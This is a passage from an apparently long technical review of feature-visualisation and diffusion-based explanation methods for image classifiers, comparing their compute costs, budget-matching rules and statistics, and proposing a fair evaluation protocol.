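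FID, plausibility and transfer accuracy all favoured MACO over the Fourier method, as people did. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a score that ranked two methods at random would agree with people half the time. Since all three scores gave the same order, the study can't show which best predicts human results. Fel and colleagues reported both these scores and human results only for the vision transformer.

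FID looks less reliable when it is compared across networks. MACO's images had a better FID for the vision transformer than for ResNetV2, yet people found the transformer harder to understand than ResNet50 or VGG16. This is only weak evidence that more realistic images aren't always more helpful, because ResNetV2 and ResNet50 are different networks.

The only human evidence on the CLIP scores comes from ratings. DEXTER scored higher than DiffExplainer on both versions of CLIP-IQA, but a single average can't show the difference that Carnemolla and colleagues found between concepts and perceptual attributes. In the small study by Zhou and colleagues, another automatic quality score clearly favoured MACO over DiffExplainer, while four raters found the two about equally clear.

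#### The missing test of diffusion explainers

No prediction test of a diffusion explainer appears to have been published, so nobody knows whether DiffExplainer, DEXTER or DiG-IN helps people predict a unit's behaviour better than natural exemplars do. Their images look like photographs, which might make them easier to match with test photographs, and the search can leave out irrelevant things that happen to appear in the exemplars. But the generator may add other irrelevant details.

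The MIS could give a quick first estimate, but nobody has calibrated it for these images. DreamSim also builds partly on CLIP-style models, so it may share some of the generator's errors.

The task with covered photographs would be a good starting point for a human test. Each participant sees only one kind of image, so researchers can add a new condition without repeating the old ones, as Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues point out. One new group could answer the same questions using images that a diffusion explainer made for the same GoogLeNet channels. A second new group could see images that the same generator made for other channels. If both groups were equally accurate, the images made for the tested channels would be no more useful than realistic images made for other channels.

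## What each method spends to make an image

The images in a fair test may take very different amounts of resources to make. MACO produces one in under half a minute, while DEXTER takes about ten minutes just to find its prompt. These times cover only part of the resources each method uses.

| When the cost arises | What it includes |
|---|---|
| At every step | passes through the target network and the generator, and the memory to store them |
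| For every unit | steps, restarts and discarded images |
| For every target network | tuning the settings, finding reference photographs |
| Once, for everyone | training the generator |

Papers usually report steps or seconds, which mostly describe the first two rows.

### What happens in one step

A step is one update of whatever the search changes, and the computation it requires differs between methods. In MACO, a step runs a random crop through the target network and passes the gradient back. If a program averages the gradient over 16 crops before each update, 256 steps take 4,096 evaluations of the target network.

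DeepInversion evaluates a whole batch at each step, so with a batch of 64, each step takes 64 evaluations but also improves 64 images. When VITAL explains a hidden neuron rather than a class output, each step also calculates relevance scores, which Görgün and colleagues count as one more backward pass through the network. In their timings, a hidden neuron takes about 3 to 4.5 times as long, even though they match features at four layers instead of five.

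DEXTER makes one image per step, using four denoising passes. Its 2,000-step search for a hidden feature therefore needs 2,000 evaluations of the target network and 8,000 passes through the denoising network, plus backpropagation through all of them.

DiG-IN's steps probably take the most computation, partly because Augustin and colleagues save memory by recomputing intermediate values. If one forward pass through the denoising network is one unit of work, a backward pass is also about one unit, because the network's weights are frozen. If DEXTER makes one noise prediction per denoising step, it uses 4 units for the forward passes and 4 for the backward passes, or 8 per optimisation step.

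Suppose DiG-IN uses 20 denoising steps and makes two predictions at each, one with the prompt and one with the null text. One DiG-IN step would then use 120 units: 40 for the forward pass, 40 for recomputation and 40 for the backward pass. That is as many as 15 DEXTER steps would use.

GPU memory can also limit image quality. DeepInversion produced much worse images when it optimised them one at a time than in batches of 64, so someone whose GPU holds only a few images can't get its best results by running it longer.

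### Published step counts and run times

A dash in this table marks a missing figure, not a cost of zero.

| Method and task | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 256 | 23–28 seconds |
| VITAL, class output | – | about 40 seconds |
| VITAL, hidden neuron | – | 2–3 minutes |
| DeepInversion | – | 1–3 minutes |
| DEXTER, words for a biased class | 1,000, run four times | – |
| DEXTER, hidden feature | 2,000 | – |
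| DEXTER, report on a class | up to 5,000 | – |
| DEXTER, class output, task not stated | – | about 10 minutes |
| DiffExplainer | – | – |
| DiG-IN | – | – |

(For DiffExplainer, Pennisi and colleagues leave the training details to their supplement. The paper itself says only that each image takes fewer than ten denoising steps.)

The times for MACO, VITAL and DeepInversion come from Görgün and colleagues, who don't state their hardware or step counts. The figure of 256 steps for MACO comes from Fel and colleagues, who used a different optimiser and made images of 512 by 512 pixels. If the timed MACO runs also used 256 steps, each step took about a tenth of a second, but neither paper confirms this.

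It is unclear whether DeepInversion takes three minutes to make one image or a batch of 64. Görgün and colleagues say that the time depends on the setting, and they ran the method both ways. DeepInversion is the fastest of the three methods if the time is for a batch, at 2.8 seconds per image, and the slowest if it is for a single image.

VITAL's times include computing the reference distributions, but probably not finding the reference patches for a hidden neuron. Görgün and colleagues searched the whole ImageNet training set, about 1.28 million photographs. To finish in three minutes, the network would have to process more than 7,000 photographs a second, even with only one patch from each. However, one search can serve every neuron if the program records all their activations. They note that a subset of the photographs could also be enough.

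#### DEXTER's ten minutes

*DEXTER* reports about ten minutes per class but not the number of steps this covers. That would be 0.6 seconds per step for a search of 1,000 steps, or 0.12 seconds per step for 5,000.

The shorter search seems more likely. Generating 100 images and writing the report takes about 15 seconds, or at most 0.15 seconds per image, without gradients. An optimisation step should take longer, because it makes an image and then passes a gradient back through the whole system. This is only a rough check, because the 15 seconds include writing the report and the program may make several images at once.

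The experiments ran on three H100 data-centre GPUs. One search uses 30 minutes of GPU time if it occupies all three, or ten minutes if each GPU handles a different class.

#### What these times mean for an evaluation

Görgün and colleagues made images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes with three seeds. At 40 seconds per image, this would take VITAL about 33 hours for each target network. At ten minutes per search, the same experiment would take DEXTER 500 hours, or about three weeks. This may be one reason the DEXTER experiments on ImageNet used 30 classes, which take five hours.

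### Many images from one search

A MACO run produces one image, while a DEXTER search produces a prompt that can generate any number of them. DEXTER therefore has a high fixed cost and a low cost per image. Using 25 seconds for a MACO image, the total times in seconds for n images of one class are

DEXTER: 600 + 0.15n

MACO: 25n

The two are equal when n = 600/(25 − 0.15), which is about 24.

| Images of one class | DEXTER | MACO |
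|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 25 seconds |
| 10 | 10 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 24 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 100 | 10 minutes | 42 minutes |

MACO is much cheaper for someone who wants a few images per unit, and DEXTER is cheaper for someone who wants a hundred.

The figure of 24 is an estimate, because the two times come from different machines. It also depends on whether we count elapsed time or GPU time. If both methods were timed on the same kind of GPU, but a DEXTER search used three of them at once, the totals in GPU time would cross at about 73 images.

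#### Why 100 images are not 100 searches

Images generated from one DEXTER prompt differ only in their starting noise, so they all share the strengths and flaws of the search that found the prompt. MACO runs a separate search for each seed.

This matters when the images are used to estimate how well a method works. Suppose we run m searches for a unit and make n images from each. The variance of the average score is

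σ_s²/m + σ_i²/(mn)

Here σ_s is the standard deviation between searches and σ_i is the standard deviation between images from the same search. Extra images reduce only the second term.

Suppose the hit rate averages 50% but varies between searches with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each image is either a hit or a miss, so σ_i is about 50 points.

| Searches | Images per search | Standard error |
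|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 11.2 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.1 points |
| 4 | 25 | 7.1 points |

Making ten times as many images from one prompt barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 100 images over four searches reduces it by more than a third. The stable hit counts that *DEXTER* reports reflect only the second term of the formula.

If the aim is 24 separate searches, DEXTER's advantage disappears. They would take four hours, compared with ten minutes for 24 runs of MACO.

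### Failed searches and discarded images

Some seeds lead DiffExplainer to a poor local optimum, where no small change to the prompt improves the result but a very different prompt would. The method draws new noise at every step, so the gradients can differ between two searches early on and lead them to different prompts.

When a search fails, the usual remedy is to restart with another seed. Pennisi and colleagues don't say how often searches fail, but we can calculate how many searches are needed for any failure rate. If each search succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k searches succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

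| Searches that succeed | Average number until the first success | Number for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 2 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 3 |
| 50% | 2 | 5 |

The average applies if someone can recognise a failure and stop at the first success. Otherwise, the researcher has to choose the number of searches in advance. Restarts add a lot of time when each search takes a long, fixed time. If DEXTER needed five searches per class, they would take 50 minutes, and its total time would not fall below MACO's until about 121 images.

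Restarts can also add information. Carnemolla and colleagues ran DEXTER four times to find four words for each class of a biased classifier, each time excluding the words it had already found. For comparison, they took the most frequent words from a single run. They used each set of words to sort photographs into groups and measured the results with the F1 score, where 1 is perfect. For one class, four runs scored 0.76 and a single run scored 0.66 or 0.67. For the other class, four runs scored 0.99 and a single run scored 0.98.

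The four runs helped noticeably with one class but required up to four times as much computation as one run. Part of the gain may come from excluding words found in earlier runs, which forces the search to find a new one. An ordinary restart doesn't exclude these words, so it may find the same one again.

#### The cost of an image worth keeping

A completed run may still produce an image that the researcher discards. In the ResNet50 experiment by Görgün and colleagues, the target network assigned 29.43% of MACO's images and 99.90% of VITAL's to the intended class. If a researcher kept only those images, MACO would need about 3.4 runs, or 85 seconds, for each image kept, compared with 40 seconds for VITAL.

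This assumes that every run has the same chance of success. For some classes, every seed may fail, and no number of runs would be enough.

Once DEXTER has a prompt, it loses less time to discarded images. About 75% of its images were hits in its own experiments, so each hit takes about 0.2 seconds. If only hits counted, DEXTER would take less total time than MACO from about 7 images onward instead of 24, although the two hit rates come from different networks and sets of classes.

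DEXTER can also discard many images during its search. To collect 50 images that the network classifies as intended for its written reports, it runs for up to 5,000 steps, so it can make up to 100 images for each one it keeps.

### Tuning

Run times leave out the searches that researchers ran while choosing their settings. Carnemolla and colleagues, for example, chose the number of adjustable vectors by testing four values on eight classes. At ten minutes each, those 32 searches took more than five hours.

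Tuning can also favour one method in a comparison. Görgün and colleagues weight the layers in VITAL's loss differently for different networks. They give the final block a weight of 100 for DenseNet121 and 0.1 for ViT-L-32, and the first block a weight of 10 for ConvNeXt. Most other weights are 1. For MACO, they describe one learning rate and one set of transformations, which they took from the original paper.

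The VITAL paper does tune the other methods a little. It tries two resolutions for MACO and the Fourier method and two batch sizes for DeepInversion, and its main table uses the better setting for each. VITAL's lead on CLIP accuracy is also probably too large for tuning to explain all of it. But a researcher who applies VITAL to a new network may have to find new weights, and the 40 seconds per image don't include that work.

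MACO has no penalty weight to tune, but Fel and colleagues still had to choose the noise, the crop size, the learning rate and the number of steps.

### Photographs and pretrained generators

The methods also need different amounts of data, and most of it comes from outside the target network.

| Method | Photographs the user needs | Pretrained models besides the target network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInversion | none | none |
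| MACO | a collection to average once | none |
| VITAL | about 50 per class, or a dataset to search | none |
| DiffExplainer | none | Stable Diffusion with CLIP's text encoder |
| DEXTER | none | the same, plus BERT, and ChatGPT for reports |
| DiG-IN, hidden neuron | those that most activate the neuron | Stable Diffusion with CLIP's text encoder, and a vision-language model |

MACO's requirement is the easiest to meet among the methods that use photographs. Fel and colleagues point out that the average spectrum needs calculating only once. Anyone can then reuse it for other units and networks without the photographs.

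VITAL needs suitable photographs for every unit, but they don't have to come from the target network's training set. When Görgün and colleagues took the photographs from ImageNet's test set instead, ResNet50 still classified 99.27% of the generated images as intended, while CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.62% to 61.63%. Someone without the network's training data can therefore use VITAL, with a moderate loss of accuracy, if similar labelled photographs are available.

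#### What "data-free" means

*DEXTER* describes its method as "data-free" because it needs neither the target network's training images nor their labels, which is an advantage when those images are private or lost. The method still relies on photographs through Stable Diffusion, whose developers trained it on what Augustin and colleagues describe as a large set of image-text pairs. DeepInversion is closer to fully data-free, because everything it uses is stored in the target network.

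In one experiment, Carnemolla and colleagues used the words DEXTER found to correct biased classifiers. Their results table marks DEXTER as the only method that uses no data, but that is true only of finding the words, which required no photographs. The next stage compared the words with the photographs in the dataset, and the last stage trained a new classifier on those photographs.

The DEXTER paper also tests whether doing without photographs made the method's written reports worse. It compares them with a second set of reports written from the real training images. The similarity in meaning between the two sets ranged from 0.85 to 0.92, where 1 is the maximum. This suggests that the generated images led to much the same conclusions, but all the reports followed one template and discussed the same age groups, which would make them similar anyway.

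#### Who pays for the generator

Training Stable Diffusion took far more compute than any search in this comparison, but its developers trained it once and many people have used it since. A researcher who downloads it to explain one classifier adds almost nothing to the total. The comparison can therefore reasonably leave pretraining out of the compute per image, as long as it states which pretrained models each method needs.

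That reasoning fails when no suitable generator exists. Suppose the target network classifies microscope images of cells, which Stable Diffusion draws badly. The researcher would have to train or adapt a generator, which requires a large collection of microscope images and adds to the work of producing the explanation. VITAL might need only 50 images per class.

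## Running a fair comparison under different budgets

MACO did very well in one benchmark and badly in another. Fel and colleagues used it to make images for classes of ResNetV2, and each of six other classifiers assigned 82% to 97% of the images to the intended class. Görgün and colleagues used MACO on ResNet50, and ResNet50 itself assigned only 29.43% of the images to the intended class. The second test should be easier, because MACO optimised the images for the same network that classified them.

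### Why MACO's two records differ

The budget is one possible cause, but the experiments differ in almost every other respect too.

| | Fel and colleagues | Görgün and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target network | ResNetV2 | ResNet50 |
| Judged by | six other classifiers | ResNet50 itself |
| Images | 500 classes, one each | 1,000 classes, three each |
| Resolution | 512 pixels | 224 pixels |
| Optimiser | NAdam, learning rate 1 | Adam, learning rate 1 |
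| Steps | 256 | not stated |

The code may also differ. Görgün and colleagues say in their supplement that they used published code or settings for two of the other methods, but they don't name the code they used for MACO.

When Görgün and colleagues raised the image resolution from 224 to 1,024 pixels, MACO's accuracy fell from 29.43% to 2.10% on ResNet50 and from 66.07% to 21.07% on ConvNeXt. Fel and colleagues used 512 pixels. If accuracy falls steadily as images get larger, that resolution should have given a result below 29.43%, but theirs was higher.

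Some of the apparent effect of resolution may be due to budget. A 1,024 × 1,024 image has about 21 times as many pixels as a 224 × 224 image, so the same number of steps may leave it further from finished.

MACO's accuracy also depends on the target network. With the same settings at 224 pixels, it ranged from 9.20% on DenseNet121 to 66.07% on ConvNeXt. But the gap between the papers also appears for vision transformers. Other classifiers recognised 64% and 81% of the images that Fel and colleagues made for two transformers, while the two transformers in the other paper recognised 25% and 44% of the images made for them. The gap is therefore probably due in part to something common to all the runs, such as the code, the number of steps or the way images were prepared for the classifier.

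A test on 90 hidden neurons of ResNet50 supports the same conclusion. Görgün and colleagues compared each neuron's response to the generated images with its response to the 50 photographs that activate it most. An AUC of 0.5 means that the neuron responds about equally strongly to both sets.

| Method | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| MACO | 0.26 | −0.97 |
| VITAL | 0.56 | 0.16 |

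Searches for the highest activation usually reach much higher activations than the strongest photographs, but here Fourier and MACO did not. The searches may have stopped too early. The random crops and noise could also be responsible, since removing them more than doubled MACO's logits on FlexiViT.

The published details aren't enough to separate these causes. An experimenter could separate them by starting from one paper's setup and changing the network, resolution, steps and code one at a time, using the same classifiers to score every image.

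### Four rules for matching budgets

There is no neutral way to give two different methods the same budget. Each rule answers a different question and favours different methods.

| Rule | Question | Methods it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' defaults | What does someone get by running the published code? | those with long default searches or settings tuned for the tested network |
| Equal target-network evaluations | Which method makes the best use of the target network? | those that do most of their work in a generator |
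| Equal time on one machine | Which method gives the best result in, say, ten minutes? | those with fast code that fits the machine's memory |
| Score plotted against cost | At which budgets is each method better? | none in advance, but the choice of cost measure matters |

#### Authors' defaults

Running each method with its default settings is the easiest rule to follow, and it keeps rival researchers from choosing bad settings for a method. But it is a poor test of efficiency, because one method's defaults may take 20 times as long to run as another's.

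A method may also lack a single default, so a table that gives only its name may not show which version was tested. DeepInversion has an ordinary version and one that optimises the image at several resolutions. With batches of 64, ResNet50 recognised 100% of the images from the ordinary version and 50.47% of those from the multi-resolution version. On DenseNet121, the figures were 100% and 31.30%.

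#### Equal target-network evaluations

This rule makes sense when access to the target is scarce, for example when the target is a paid online service or a living brain. It doesn't count the generator's computation, so a diffusion explainer can make many denoising passes per image without using up its budget.

Suppose each method may evaluate the target network 2,000 times for one hidden unit.

| Method | Evaluations per search | Searches within the budget |
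|---|---|---|
| LINE | about 105 | 19 |
| MACO, one crop per step | 256 | nearly 8 |
| DEXTER | 2,000 | 1 |
| MACO, 16 crops per step | 4,096 | about half of one |

The figure for LINE is based on the procedure that Zaigrajew and colleagues describe. LINE scores ten starting concepts, ten new ones and a final summary, with five images for each. But it also runs 50,000 photographs through the network to choose some of the starting concepts. One pass can serve every neuron, so it adds little computation per neuron when explaining a whole layer, but it uses 25 times the entire budget when explaining only one neuron.

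The count should also separate evaluations with gradients from those without. LINE only reads the neuron's activation, while MACO and DEXTER also need a backward pass. The backward pass roughly doubles the computation, so 1,000 gradient steps take about as much as 2,000 evaluations without gradients.

The same rule applies to comparing optimisers. The experimenter keeps the unit, the generator and any penalty the same, gives each optimiser the same number of evaluations, and changes only the method for picking the next image. Any difference in activation must then come from the optimiser or its settings. Neither MACO paper includes such a test, so the effect of using NAdam instead of Adam is unknown.

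Counting evaluations works badly for Vis-Lens, which Zhao and colleagues trained once for each target instead of running a search for each image. It uses almost no compute per image if we exclude training, but if we include training, the compute per image depends on how many images we generate.

#### Equal time on one machine

A time budget covers everything that happens during a search, so we don't have to decide how many target-network passes equal one denoising pass. Time is also what most users care about. But the result depends on the machine. For example, a small GPU can't hold the large batches that DeepInversion needs.

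Memory also affects which generator a method can use. Zaigrajew and colleagues point out that gradient-based explainers need every part of the system to be differentiable and use a lot of memory, which often limits them to older generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5. LINE needs no gradients and can use newer generators. If the two methods use different generators, a better result for LINE could come from its search or from its generator, and only running both with the same generator would show which.

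#### Score plotted against cost

The most informative approach is to record each method's score throughout the search and plot it against the budget used. If the curves cross, the better method depends on the budget, and a table with a single budget would not show this.

Stopping searches that start badly saves time, but it may discard some that would have ended well. *Toward Optimal Run Racing* (2017) reports an experiment with 50 training runs of a language model in which the early rankings were often very misleading. Training a network differs from generating an image, but the test is easy to repeat by comparing the ranking of the searches after a tenth of the steps with their final ranking. If the early ranking doesn't predict the final one, all the searches need to finish.

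#### Matching the result instead of the cost

Another approach is to hold one result fixed and compare the others, as Zhou and colleagues did with activation. This comparison doesn't show how much computation each method needed to reach the fixed result.

Matching at several levels is better than matching at one. Zhou and colleagues compared a hard threshold with their softer weighting at three average scores in a two-dimensional toy problem. The table gives the distance from the natural distribution, where lower is better.

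| Average score | Threshold | Soft weighting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.11 |

The order is the same each time, but the advantage at 7 is twice as large as at 5.

Neither MACO's benchmark nor VITAL's includes diffusion explainers, and it is unclear whether anyone has run a budget-matched test of direct methods against them.

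### The expected best of several runs

A method that needs little compute per run can use a larger budget for restarts. To include restarts in a plot of score against compute, we need the expected best score from n runs.

Let F(v) be the probability that one run scores at most v. All n runs score at most v with probability F(v)ⁿ, provided they are independent. The expected best is therefore

θ_n = ∫ v dF(v)ⁿ

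*Show Your Work* (2019) proposes reporting this quantity for different values of n to show how a language model's score depends on the number of settings tried. The same formula applies to image searches with different random seeds.

In practice, F is unknown, so we estimate it from B completed runs. With the scores sorted from v₁ (lowest) to v_B (highest), the estimate is

Σ v_i [ (i/B)ⁿ − ((i−1)/B)ⁿ ]

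The term in brackets is the chance that v_i is the highest of n scores drawn from the list with replacement.

#### Criticism of the estimate

Suppose three runs score 4, 6 and 11, and we want the expected best of two. The formula gives (1 × 4 + 3 × 6 + 5 × 11)/9, or about 8.6. But three of the nine possible draws pick the same run twice, so they contain only one run. Using only pairs of different runs gives (6 + 11 + 11)/3, or about 9.3.

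The first estimate is therefore too low on average, while the second is unbiased. This bias grows as n approaches B. For the best of three, the first estimate is 9.4, even though the best of the three runs scored 11.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) critiques this estimator. However, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which of two models was better. It suggests that low variance and low mean squared error may matter more than avoiding bias. The best way to reduce both bias and variance is to do many more runs than the largest n on the curve.

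The curve also flattens as it approaches the highest score observed, because the formula can't produce anything higher. *Show Your Work* notes this effect. More restarts could therefore still improve the score even when the curve is flat.

#### Twenty-four cheap runs against one costly run

DEXTER takes about ten minutes to find a prompt, enough time for 24 runs of MACO at 25 seconds each. In an example with these times and invented scores, a fast method's runs average 50 and a slow method's average 65. Both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10.

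| Time | Cheap runs | Expected best | Costly runs | Expected best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 24 | 69.5 | 1 | 65.0 |
| 20 minutes | 48 | 72.3 | 2 | 70.6 |
| 40 minutes | 96 | 74.9 | 4 | 75.3 |
| 100 minutes | 240 | 78.1 | 10 | 80.4 |

When each method is run once, the slower one leads by 15 points. But in ten minutes, the slower method completes one run and the faster method completes 24. The faster method then leads by 4.5 points, and there is an 81% chance that at least one of its runs scores above 65. By 40 minutes, the slower method has caught up, because going from one run to four helps it more than going from 24 to 96 helps the faster method.

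Real scores won't follow this pattern exactly. Many scores have a maximum, and a method that fails on certain units may fail with every seed. The faster method might also do better with a few longer runs than with many short ones, so its users should be free to spend the ten minutes either way. Likewise, someone using DEXTER could stop the search slightly early and choose the best of several images from the same prompt.

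### The score that selects an image can't also judge it

Part of any score is error, so choosing the highest of many scores tends to pick images whose scores were inflated by large errors. The example left this out by assuming that a higher score means a better image.

Suppose each score is the sum of the image's real quality, with a standard deviation of 6 between runs, and an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 8. The score's standard deviation is still 10 (√(36 + 64)), but only 36% of its variance comes from quality. The best of 24 low-budget runs scores 19.5 points above average, but its quality is on average only about 7 points above average (0.36 × 19.5).

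| At ten minutes | Score used for selection | Real quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 24 cheap runs | 69.5 | 57 |
| One costly run | 65 | 65 |

Reporting the score used for selection would rank the wrong method first. A second score, with errors unrelated to those of the first, would average 57 for one method and 65 for the other, which would rank them correctly.

Some of the error comes from luck, such as a prompt that happened to get good starting noise. Scoring the chosen prompt on new images removes only this part of the error. For example, a researcher could choose the best of four DEXTER prompts using 50 images from each, then report the hit rate on 100 new images from the chosen prompt.

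Fresh images don't help if the search exploits a weakness of the target network. For example, the supplement by Görgün and colleagues includes results for Plug-In Inversion, another direct method. ConvNeXt classified 100% of its images as intended, but CLIP recognised only 1.97%. Selecting the images that ConvNeXt accepts would keep all of them, so the reported score needs to come from another network or from people.

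Results for LINE also depend on whether the reported score resembles the one used for selection. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with Describe-and-Dissect on 100 neurons of a ResNet50 trained to recognise places. Describe-and-Dissect does not repeatedly refine its descriptions.

| Score | LINE | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| MAD | 4.27 | 2.74 |
| Correlation with image-text similarity | 0.036 | 0.057 |

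The AUC and MAD measure the neuron's response to images generated from the phrase, much as LINE's own search does. The last score measures whether the neuron responds more strongly to images that a separate image-text model, SigLIP, rates as closer to the phrase. LINE kept its overall advantage on this score, coming first for four of the six networks and second to Describe-and-Dissect for the two trained on places.

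Zhao and colleagues also ran an independent check. They predicted brain responses to Vis-Lens's images using a model fitted to one person, then repeated this with a model fitted to someone else. The average increase over seven brain regions barely changed, from 0.87 to 0.84. In one region, the visual word form area, the increase fell from 0.87 to 0.65, and the decrease that the method produced there shrank from 0.28 to 0.09. The check supports the general result, but the figures for a single region are less certain.

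### Choosing units and baselines

Researchers can change the result of a comparison by choosing different units, even if they treat every method equally. DEXTER led the class-name prompt by 19.9 points on classes with spurious features and by 1.5 points on classes with core features. *DEXTER* uses 15 classes of each kind, which gives an average lead of 10.7 points. If only one class in ten had spurious features, the average lead would be about 3.3 points (0.1 × 19.9 + 0.9 × 1.5).

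A balanced sample works well for studying both kinds of class, but its average describes ImageNet only if ImageNet has the same balance. Random selection avoids this problem. A researcher who wants enough examples of a rare kind of unit can select randomly within each kind and report the kinds separately.

The choice of layers can also favour one kind of method. Zaigrajew and colleagues concentrate on deep layers, where neurons tend to respond to things that have names, and this suits methods based on words. A comparison limited to early layers, where neurons tend to respond to colours and textures, might favour direct methods.

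#### Baselines that need little or no search

Class outputs need a baseline of images generated from a prompt containing the class name. Hidden units have no name, so they need a different control, such as images that the same generator made for another unit.

Natural exemplars work for both kinds of unit, and they take little compute per unit when one dataset search covers many units. Suppose a GPU can process 1,000 photographs a second. Running all 1.28 million ImageNet training images through the network then takes 21 minutes, about as long as two DEXTER searches, and provides exemplars for every unit. For a single unit, about 50 runs of MACO would fit in the same 21 minutes. A compute curve should therefore be labelled with the number of units that share the dataset search.

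#### Equal tuning

Every method needs equally thorough tuning. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* explains that a smaller language model can look better than a larger one when the tuning budget is small, but worse when the budget increases.

Giving both methods "the same opportunity" for tuning could mean the same amount of time or the same number of settings. In ten hours, testing each setting on ten units, someone could try six settings for DEXTER but 144 for MACO. Trying six settings for each would take ten hours for DEXTER and 25 minutes for MACO. Equal time better suits a comparison based on time, while an equal number of settings better suits one based on authors' defaults with light adjustment. The units used for tuning must not appear in the final test, because settings chosen to suit those units would have an unfair advantage on them.

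### Statistics over units

*DEXTER* reports an average of 75.43 hits per 100 images for its own prompts and 64.73 for the class-name prompt. The standard deviations across classes are 23.17 and 31.34. If we treat the two sets of 30 classes as unrelated samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(23.17²/30 + 31.34²/30) ≈ 7.1

The lead of 10.7 points is thus about 1.5 standard errors, and researchers usually look for about two before treating a difference as more than chance. (The overall standard deviations in the table are simple averages of those for the two groups. Calculating from the groups directly gives about 1.4.)

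Counting images instead of classes would be a mistake, because 100 images from one prompt provide a lot of evidence about one class but none about the 970 ImageNet classes that were not tested. Treating each method's 3,000 images as independent would understate the standard error, at about 1.2 points, and put the lead at nine standard errors.

#### Comparing the methods class by class

The unpaired calculation ignores the fact that both methods used the same classes. Some classes are easy for any prompt, and this variation cancels out if we subtract one method's hits from the other's for each class. The standard error then depends on the correlation r between the two sets of results:

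√( (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂) / 30 )

| Correlation between the methods' results | Standard error | DEXTER's lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

The averages therefore aren't enough to tell whether DEXTER's advantage over the class name is well supported. That depends on a correlation, which anyone with the hits for each class could compute in a few minutes.

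If a method runs several searches per unit, their scores should be averaged before the subtraction. The sample size is the number of units, so more searches make each unit's score more precise but can't replace more units.

#### How many units are enough

The number of units depends on how much the difference between the methods varies from unit to unit. When Carnemolla and colleagues added a visual cue to the class name, the 95% interval for the change in hits was about 7 to 25 points. With 30 classes, this implies a standard deviation of roughly 24 points. Rounding up to 25, the number of units needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference d at the usual 5% level is about

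n = 7.85 × 25² / d²

| Real difference | Units needed |
|---|---|
| 20 points | about 12 |
| 10 points | about 50 |
| 5 points | about 200 |

Thirty classes are enough to find large differences, but a five-point improvement would usually go undetected.

### A complete protocol

The following plan compares MACO, VITAL and DEXTER on class outputs and hidden units. The sample sizes are based on the assumption that a ten-point difference is worth detecting.

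1. Write down the question, the main score and the main comparison before generating any images. The main rule is equal time on one GPU, with target-network evaluations as a second measure of cost.
2. Choose one convolutional network and one vision transformer. From each, randomly select 50 class outputs and 50 hidden units for the test, spreading the hidden units over early, middle and late layers. Set aside another ten of each kind for tuning.
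3. Spend ten GPU-hours tuning each method on each network, then fix the settings. Also run the authors' defaults on the tuning units, to check that the code roughly reproduces published results.
4. Give every method 40 minutes per test unit. This is enough for about four DEXTER searches or 96 runs of MACO, and one set of runs can supply every point on the cost curve. Save all the images, including failures.
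5. Add natural exemplars for every unit, class-name prompts for class outputs, and images made by the same generator for a different unit.
6. At budgets of one, ten and 40 minutes, choose each method's image by the target unit's activation. Record the average over all completed runs as well as the best, and mark a budget as too small if a method has produced nothing yet.
7. Score class outputs with a classifier that took no part in generating or selecting the images and wasn't trained on captions. For hidden units, measure activation relative to natural exemplars as a check on the search, not as the main result.
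8. Give people a prediction test on at least 20 of the hidden units, with at least 50 participants for each kind of image, including natural exemplars and no images. Test fewer methods if necessary, but keep both baselines.
9. Subtract the methods' scores unit by unit. Calculate a 95% interval by repeatedly resampling the units, and give separate results for each network and kind of unit.

The searches in step 4 take 33 hours for 50 units and one method. With three methods, two networks and two kinds of unit, the total is 400 GPU-hours, or about two days on eight GPUs. Tuning adds 60 hours. A smaller project could leave out one network, which is better than cutting the number of units to 25 in each group.

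The published report then needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the comparison:

- the GPU, its memory, the batch size and the time for each search
- steps, crops per step, and forward and backward passes through the target network and the generator
- image resolution and how the images were resized, cropped or rescaled before scoring
- the code version and the exact weights of every network
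- settings tried during tuning, and the time this took
- the number of searches, failures and discarded images, and the rule for selecting an image
- all photographs and pretrained models that each method used
- the score for every unit and every search, so that others can run a paired test
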